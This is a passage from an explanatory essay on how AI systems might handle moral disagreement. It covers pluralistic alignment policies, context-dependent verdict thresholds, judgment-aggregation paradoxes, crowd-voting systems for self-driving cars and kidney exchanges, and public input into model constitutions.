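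| Follow the user's or community's values | "You've said family comes first, so by your own standards it was wrong." | May misjudge her values or just flatter her |
| Decline to judge | "That's for you to decide." | Gives her no help |

Under the majority policy, Nina would get the same reply if 99 of the 100 raters had called her choice wrong. A sample of 100 also barely establishes which side has the majority, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of people who would call her choice wrong runs from about 50 to 69 percent.

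*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to represent a range of values instead of one. In Overton pluralism, the model gives all the reasonable answers, which corresponds to setting out the main positions. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a sizable part of the population agrees with it. A builder could survey people, group similar answers and include those that reach a minimum level of support. If the minimum is 30 percent, Nina reads both positions, but if it is 45 percent, she reads only the majority's.

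Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen range of answers creates false balance. If 97 of 100 raters had condemned Nina, the two-sided reply would mislead her. The researchers suggest stating how much support each position has, which combines the second and third policies. This is probably the best default for personal advice. But it requires a longer answer, and people tend to prefer assertive replies, so training on their preferences may discourage it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to give several perspectives. An earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers.

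Under the fourth policy, steerable pluralism, the model faithfully adopts a given perspective. This suits the hotel chain, and Nina too if she has told the chatbot what she values. The builder still has to decide which perspectives the model may adopt, and a broad label such as "conservative" encourages stereotypes. Correct verdicts also don't prove that the steering worked. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that in one of the areas of organizational decision-making it covers, models were about equally accurate in their final answers even though they differed greatly in how well they followed an organization's way of deciding.

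In distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Each user sees only one verdict, not the split. If many people asked Nina's question, 60 percent would read "wrong" and 40 percent "not wrong", and two of them picked at random would get opposite verdicts 48 percent of the time. Such a model is useful for simulating a survey but bad for giving advice. Sorensen and colleagues add that it would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

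The usual training for chatbots seems to make models less distributionally pluralistic. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers with people's survey answers, both before and after this training. For Gemma 7B, the distance between the model's answers and Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. These are old models, but a builder who wants this kind of pluralism should test for the same effect.

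Declining to judge doesn't fit any of the three definitions. It makes sense when a missing fact would settle the matter, but the model could then ask for that fact. For example, asking Nina whether her brother had other helpers would be more useful than telling her to decide for herself.

### When the system has to act

Suppose Nina's assistant also manages her calendar, and the friend's offer expires in ten minutes. Reporting the split or setting out the positions helps only if Nina reads the message in time. If she doesn't, the offer expires, so declining to judge has the same result as siding with her brother.

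That leaves three options: the model can give the majority's verdict, follow somebody's values or hold a lottery. If people are split 60 to 40, a lottery with the same odds gives the minority view 40 percent of the decisions. It would agree with a randomly chosen person 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the majority's verdict. The coin flips in Dickerson and colleagues' study suggest that some people want a lottery when two patients have equal claims to a kidney. But other drivers need to predict what a self-driving car will do, so randomness causes a problem there that it doesn't cause in a hospital's waiting list.

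The calendar assistant should follow Nina's values, because it is acting for her and she can apologize to her brother afterward. This argument is much weaker for a self-driving car, because the pedestrians never agreed to the owner's values and nobody can undo the outcome.

### Thresholds that depend on context

A builder may want verdicts on clear cases and something more cautious on the rest. Aijaz, Batra and colleagues, in *Moral Compass*, which they presented at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI in 2025, propose a way to draw the line. Their program scores an action's consequences (*C*), the ethical principles it upholds or violates (*P*) and the intention behind it (*I*), each from −1 to 1. It then adds them up:

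score = *w*₁*C* + *w*₂*P* + *w*₃*I*.

The weights depend on which moral theory the user or field favors. An action is "morally right" if its score is above a threshold *t*, "morally wrong" if the score is below −*t*, and "morally grey" in between.

The threshold starts from a default for the field, and ethicists verified the defaults for 17 fields. The default grey area is narrower in fields with well-documented rules, such as bioethics, than in less regulated ones, such as the ethics of AI. The program then adds the standard deviation of the three weighted parts to the default, so the grey area widens when one consideration is much larger than the others.

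Aijaz and colleagues apply this to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. They score diverting it as

0.6(−0.2) + 0.3(−0.7) + 0.1(1) = −0.23.

This action would be wrong under the default threshold of 0.2 for medical ethics. The three parts have sizes of 0.12, 0.21 and 0.10, and their standard deviation of about 0.06 raises the threshold to 0.26, which makes the action grey. Letting the five die scores −0.59, which is wrong even with its own wider threshold of 0.40.

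The adjustment uses the sizes of the parts but ignores their signs. A good intention and a bad consequence of equal weight pull the score toward zero but don't widen the grey area, although such conflict is a large part of what makes a case ambiguous. The inputs are also uncertain. A language model extracted the features and scores from 13,576 Reddit posts, and eight ethicists checked a sample of 32 cases.

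The calculation doesn't use vote shares, so an action that 95 percent of people condemn could come out as grey, and Nina's could come out as wrong. A builder who wants the threshold to reflect disagreement could apply it to the consensus level instead. For example, the chatbot might give a plain verdict on everyday manners when 75 percent of raters agree, but on ending a patient's treatment only when 95 percent do.

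### Majorities that contradict one another

Nina's dilemma contains two questions. Did she make a promise when she said "I should be able to help"? Would such a promise still bind her if her brother had other helpers? Suppose three raters all accept that going to the concert was wrong if and only if the answer to both questions is yes.

| | Did she promise? | Would it bind her? | Was breaking it wrong? |
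|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but most say that Nina made a binding promise, and most say that she did nothing wrong by breaking it. A model trained on the majority label for each question would learn this contradiction, and would repeat it more reliably as it learned the labels better.

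List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, start from a legal version of this problem. Three judges can split in the same way over whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant's behavior breached it and whether the defendant is liable. List and Pettit prove that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. They consider any procedure that meets three conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of views, as long as each person's own views are consistent and complete.
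- It gives everyone's views equal weight.
- It treats all propositions alike, so two propositions with the same supporters get the same collective answer.

No such procedure can guarantee a collective view that is complete and consistent and includes everything that follows from it. A cleverer voting rule won't solve this, so the builder has to relax at least one requirement.

A builder can take votes only on the first two questions and deduce the answer to the third, which condemns Nina. This gives a verdict with reasons, but the verdict can be one that nobody supports. In List and Pettit's example, three employees consider giving up a pay raise to buy safety equipment. A majority accepts each of the three claims in favor of the purchase: the danger is serious, the equipment works, and they can afford the loss. But each employee rejects a different claim, so all three oppose the purchase.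 Taking a vote only on the final question avoids this result, but then the model can't justify its verdict with the majority's answers to the smaller questions.

Another option is to require more than a simple majority. With *k* connected questions, accepting only answers that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of people support guarantees consistency. For Nina's three questions, that means more than two-thirds. None of the majorities in the table is big enough, so the model would give no answer to any of them, or to the original question that split people 60 to 40. The group could also appoint someone to resolve contradictions. Or its members could talk until their views line up along a single spectrum, which would make majority voting consistent for any odd number of people.

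The model can avoid this problem by reporting the split. It can report without contradiction that two of the three raters think Nina promised, two think the promise would bind her, and two think she did nothing wrong. The contradiction arises only when the model adopts each majority's answer as its own.

### Votes on driving dilemmas

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system that decides whom a self-driving car should spare. They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website. The system is meant only for emergencies when every technical way out has failed and the law doesn't determine the choice.

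The researchers describe each outcome by 23 numbers, *x*, such as how many girls, male athletes or dogs it involves and whether they are crossing legally. For each voter, they estimate a list of weights, β, that shows how much each number matters to that person. The estimated chance that the voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

Φ(β · (*x* − *z*)),

where Φ converts a difference in scores into a probability, using the normal distribution. They then average all the voters' weights into one list. In an emergency, the car calculates a score for each available outcome and picks the highest. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, many standard voting rules would accept this choice, so the builder doesn't have to decide among them.

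In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model made the same choice as a vote among the individual voter models 98.2 percent of the time when there were two outcomes, and 95.1 percent when there were ten. This is good evidence that averaging can safely replace a vote among the models, but the comparison didn't use people's actual choices, so it doesn't show that the system matches them. The voter models themselves may be poor, since each was learned from about 14 choices. In a simulation with 30 choices per voter, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3 percent of the time.

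Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine what averaging does to minorities. They imagine two groups, each unanimous. Their geometry can be used to calculate how often a 40 percent minority gets its way when the groups disagree. The more often they disagree, the more protection the minority needs, but the smaller the share of disputes it wins. It wins about 37 percent if the groups disagree on half of all dilemmas, and about 26 percent if they disagree on five-sixths of them.

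A separate vote on each dilemma would be worse still, because the minority would lose every dispute. But averaging keeps its advantage only if people answer honestly. Feffer and colleagues show that either group may gain by misreporting its preferences, and that whenever both groups settle on fixed strategies that neither wants to change, the majority wins every time. Visitors to a website had little reason to misreport, but they would have more if carmakers announced that the answers would control real cars.

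Feffer and colleagues also discuss following one randomly chosen person's preferences in each dispute. The 40 percent minority would then win 40 percent of disputes, and nobody could gain by lying, but a pedestrian's survival might depend on who was chosen.

### Votes on kidney patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, gave public judgment a smaller role. In a kidney exchange, patients trade donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. A program looks for the set of trades that produces the most transplants, and often several sets tie. The researchers used people's judgments only to break these ties.

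The researchers first asked 100 crowd workers which facts about patients should and shouldn't count, and kept the three most popular: age, health-related behavior and general health. They made up eight patients who were 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. A new group of 289 workers chose between every pair of patients. They chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94.0 percent of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission in 6.4 percent. These appear to be the answers that Dickerson and colleagues later compared with language models' answers.

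The researchers turned the choices into a score for each type of patient, so that the chance of choosing patient *i* over patient *j* is

*pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*).

The top patient's score is 1 and the next patient's is 0.24, so the model predicts that people will choose the top patient over the next about 81 percent of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues object to using such scores as measures of social benefit. Even if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 percent of the time, saving the young patient isn't necessarily worth nine times as much.

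The objection is sound, but it matters less here. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with nearly equal ones that kept the same ranking, the program's decisions hardly changed. They also never used the scores to decide whether one favored patient should outweigh two others, because they hadn't asked anyone that question.

In simulations of five years of matching, the scores only broke ties, and about 61.7 percent of patients found a match with or without them. With the scores, however, the most favored patients were almost twice as likely to find a match as the least favored. Almost all of this difference was among patients with hard-to-match combinations of blood types.

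Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. They would want medical experts to explain, for example, what skin cancer in remission means for a patient's prospects, and patients, donors and surgeons to help set the weights.

### Whose judgment should count

The first reason to rely on the public is that there is no alternative everyone accepts. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that where ethicists can't agree on principles, a system can use an approximation that society agrees on. They also cite the argument that pooling many people's views cancels out individual mistakes, which is similar to the earlier argument about marbles in a jar.

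Condorcet's jury theorem makes this argument precise. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if each has a 40 percent chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. The theorem also assumes that a right answer exists, and we can't tell from the votes on Nina's dilemma whether one does or which side is more likely to have found it. Talat and colleagues' objection to treating common views as correct therefore applies however many people vote.

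A better argument for voting is that a decision can be legitimate without being right. A town can vote for a speed limit without claiming that it is the morally correct one. But this argument only works if people know what they are voting on and have a way to change the result later. The Moral Machine's creators built it to study how people make decisions, and its visitors weren't voting on how to program cars.

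Minorities need protection under either argument. One way to protect them is to rule out certain considerations before anyone votes. Most of Freedman's participants thought race shouldn't count, so the researchers left it out of the comparisons. But they kept any consideration that more people accepted than rejected, so this filter protects a minority only while the majority wants it to. A fixed list of rights doesn't depend on the majority's continued support, though someone still has to write it.

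The builder can also change how the raters' scores are combined. Sorensen and colleagues describe formulas that range from maximizing people's average satisfaction to maximizing that of the least satisfied person. Suppose the 60 raters who condemn Nina would give the reply "Yes, it was wrong" 9 out of 10 and the other 40 would give it 2, while everyone would give a two-sided reply 6. The first reply has the higher average, 6.2, but the two-sided reply is better for the least satisfied raters. Taken to the extreme, the second approach lets one person who hates every reasonable answer determine the outcome. Both approaches also assume that a 6 from one rater means the same as a 6 from another.

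### Asking the public about rules

A builder can ask people which rules a model should follow instead of asking them to judge individual cases. Anthropic's training method Constitutional AI uses a written list of principles, and the model learns partly by checking its own answers against them. The legal analysis *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than crowd workers' opaque choices.

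Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, let members of the public contribute to the list. According to *C3AI* (2025), people proposed guidelines and voted on them, and the researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them as principles, and trained a model on the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that this model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

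The project's four leaders turned the statements into principles, so the public had no direct control over the final wording. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also points out that the principles most participants chose would govern everyone else, so the process is still a kind of majority rule. Agreement on rules can also hide disagreement about cases. Nearly everyone might vote for "Keep your promises" and then split 60 to 40 over Nina, because the rule doesn't settle whether "I should be able to help" is a promise.

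OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a process that started from cases and worked back to rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts to which people might reasonably want different answers. They ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. The two sets of rankings differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

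The 80 percent agreement is hard to interpret. If it was measured on pairs of replies, random guessing would score 50 percent. The ranking model had also trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the rules. An average across participants also doesn't show how much they disagreed with one another. OpenAI acknowledges that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone, but it focused on preferences that people shared and left the disagreements for later research.

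OpenAI's researchers and a language model turned the participants' answers into proposed changes, and an internal review decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) names two preferences that OpenAI didn't adopt, one for tailored political content and one for erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI may have had good reasons to refuse, since participants considered each prompt in isolation and weren't asked to weigh broader risks such as mass political persuasion. But participants never saw the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether OpenAI had understood them. The process is therefore a consultation in which OpenAI makes the final decisions.

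Anthropic wrote the principles in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) itself. Its summary, *Claude's new constitution*, describes the central aim as making its model Claude "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", including where people are morally uncertain or disagree. Anthropic did get outside advice, and Willison (2026) counted fifteen named external reviewers, including two Catholic clergymen. But reviewers who comment on a draft have even less control than OpenAI's participants, whose rankings could at least show where the rules differed from what people wanted.

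According to a critique on Lawfare, the document's emphasis on privacy, autonomy and individual well-being is typical of rich Western democracies, and Anthropic is explicit about this choice. The same values could easily enter a dataset of crowd verdicts through the recruitment of raters, without anyone writing them down. Someone who thinks Nina's duty to her family should outweigh her freedom to change her plans can find the document's passages on autonomy and argue against them, though the model wouldn't change unless Anthropic agreed. That person would need the per-rater records and a good deal of statistics to find the same slant in a million labels.
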